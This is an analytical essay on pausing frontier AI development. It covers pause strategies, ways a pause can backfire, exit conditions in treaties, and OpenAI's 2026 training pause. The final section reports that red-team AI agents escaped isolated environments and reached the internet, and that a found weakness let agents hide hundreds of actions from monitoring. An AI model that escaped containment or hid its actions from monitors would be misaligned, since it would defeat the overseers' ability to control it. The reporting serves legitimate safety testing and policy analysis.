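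Forethought suggests that very reliable AI systems could decide to bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 percent a year, it would be about 10 percent over a decade.

Forethought leans towards doing the opposite of Plan A at first, by stopping the growth of hardware and letting software improve slowly. This would leave less hardware available to drive rapid progress after a pause, and governments could allow more chips later if software proved harder to make safe. Letting hardware grow first and cutting it back later would mean destroying data centres that people depended on. On the other hand, extra hardware lets companies run large models that reason in readable language, while better software may produce smaller models whose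 reasoning nobody can read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If an uncontrolled explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up changes little. But if the risk is 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the stockpile could create a new danger. Forethought still thinks Plan A would lower the risk of an AI takeover overall.

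### How a pause can backfire

The later part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, can do harm. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these harms are, and each depends on particular circumstances.

| What goes wrong | Where it is most likely |
|---|---|
| Companies follow useless rules and the real risks remain | Regulators can check paperwork but can't measure danger |
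| Development moves underground or to less careful developers | People outside the rule have enough chips and skilled researchers |
| Development moves to the military, with more secrecy and a higher risk of AI-assisted coups | The pause exempts national security |
| Countries compete harder over AI | Governments hadn't yet noticed its strategic importance |
| Countries cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating | Verification is weak |
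| A recession leaves people pessimistic and readier to fight over what they have | The economy depends heavily on AI growth |
| People stay exposed to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced | The more advanced AI would be safe, and nothing simpler would help |
| A powerful enforcement system pushes society towards totalitarianism | Officials have to watch small computers as well as large data centres |
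| AI advances in a dangerous jump, or eventually becomes able to run on home computers | Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause |
| Some campaigners turn violent, or the debate becomes too polarised for careful rules | The pause comes from a mass movement against AI |
| AI companies unite to play down the risk and sideline safety researchers | They see the campaign as a threat to their business |

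Some of these harms are unlikely in 2026. The American and Chinese governments already treat AI as strategically important, so a campaign for a pause would reveal little to them. With others, avoiding one harm can make another worse. For example, a pause without a military exemption keeps the work out of secret programmes, but governments would need more intrusive inspections to enforce it.

Bostrom thinks a front-runner that uses its lead to pause avoids many of these harms. Nobody has to build an enforcement system, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the lead may be only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is also more likely to last too long, especially if it comes from public hostility to AI rather than a technical judgment. A strict worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent because development couldn't continue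 anywhere. If the United States and China were equally advanced, he thinks a more modest deal might be possible, in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

Several of his warnings concern timing. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. This does harm only if the later pause would have been more useful and the early one does make people less willing to accept it. Suppose an early pause cuts the chance of a second one from 60 to 30 percent (both numbers are invented). In the AI Futures Project's example, the later measures lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so making them 30 points less likely adds about 10 points of risk. The early pause would have to reduce the risk by more than that to be worthwhile. A successful early pause could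 also make a second one easier, as the group hopes its pilot schemes would.

If people call for a pause, don't get one, and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing their warnings. That reaction is fair if the campaigners claimed to be certain or gave a date that has passed. If they gave a 10 percent chance of disaster, a year without one is the outcome they thought more likely, but few people keep track of probabilities that carefully. A false alarm can be reasonable and still embarrass the people who raised it, as happened with the 1976 swine flu vaccinations.

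A pause can also continue after the reason for it has gone. Bostrom compares the decision to resume to that of a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Officials could likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrived. He adds that the people in charge at any given time may be fairly young and healthy, and so prefer to wait for decades. Their successors may then have their own reasons for delay. Competition would usually prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion could keep delaying.

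His own basic model gives some reason to doubt that this would happen just because the people in charge were young. If safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, someone with 60 years left to live should accept a launch once the risk falls to about 13 percent. A successor of the same age would have the same threshold, so the wait would end as long as safety work kept reducing the risk. Endless delay is more likely if officials keep moving the threshold or never wrote one down.

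### Writing the end into an agreement

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan has plenty of detail on monitoring computers and threatening to destroy them but no real procedures for making decisions. Older treaties offer little help, because none of the arms-control and environmental treaties Lennart Finke examined for his paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. These treaties mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

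| Treaty | Agreed length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a member gave two years' notice | Several members broke it in letter or spirit, and Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, which many members don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States left in 2002 |
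| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to five more | Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | The United States has used the withdrawal clause twice |

Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. He judges possible exit conditions mainly by accuracy, meaning whether they would be met only once the danger had fallen. He also considers whether everyone could tell that a condition had been met, and how much freedom it would leave governments. His ratings follow.

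| Exit condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
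| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

Anyone can tell when a fixed-term pause has expired, but the expiry date has no connection with the danger. Developers who expect the pause to lapse can prepare by buying chips and lobbying against renewal. A period without AI incidents is also weak evidence that ending the pause is safe, because the pause would have kept the most dangerous models from being built. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

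A safety test comes closest to measuring the right thing, but it is hard to design. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had accepted the first result would have lifted its limits on a system whose safeguards soon failed. Other possible tests include a mathematical proof that a system can't do certain things and a complete account of the concepts behind its answers, but researchers can't yet produce either for advanced AI.

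Governments could also let a council of experts estimate the chance of human extinction with and without the cap. But a government might refuse to sign if the council could overrule it on how much risk to take or which risks to count.

For these reasons, Finke would start the limits now and decide later how to lift them. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments can't agree on the conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it expire.

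Any government could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

This plan is weakest if governments disagree. A government that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. The limits would then disappear when the overhang was largest. If computing power doubled every six months for five years, it would grow about 1,000-fold, and by the earlier formula an 18-month takeoff could take about four days. The formula can't be trusted that far, but the estimate is still a strong reason not to remove the cap all at once.

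Finke expects governments to raise the cap in steps once the conditions are met. Applying the same schedule if negotiations fail would be safer, because the cap would then rise slowly instead of ending suddenly. Five years is also how long Harack and colleagues think states need to develop reliable checks on data centres. An agreement signed before that work began could expire just as the inspectors were ready.

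### How OpenAI decided to resume

OpenAI had to settle similar questions when it paused training in 2026. In August it kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones, checked its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

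In September, OpenAI's condition for resuming was no more precise. Kommersant (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it also wanted its models to be guided by human norms as they worked. A spokesperson expected more pauses as AI became more capable.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. It announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A pause that short produces almost no overhang, because computing power that doubles every six months grows by only 4 percent in 11 days.

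Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training systems. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the outside. OpenAI repaired the faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and cut frontier training off from the internet.

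This was a serious test, and it found real problems. But it mainly tested containment, which makes escape harder, and gave little evidence of whether the model would try to escape. The second part of the September condition, about human norms, is much harder to check.

OpenAI also decided for itself whether it had met its conditions, and the public learned of the decision three weeks later. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the repairs. OpenAI's decision would have been much easier to trust if it had published a pass mark when it paused and let outsiders check the result before it restarted.

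By November, OpenAI had a more regular procedure. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and accepts that this slows its releases.

OpenAI's ban on internet access during training has no clear end. The company plans to keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't explained what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It could therefore keep the ban for years or lift it next month without breaking its word.
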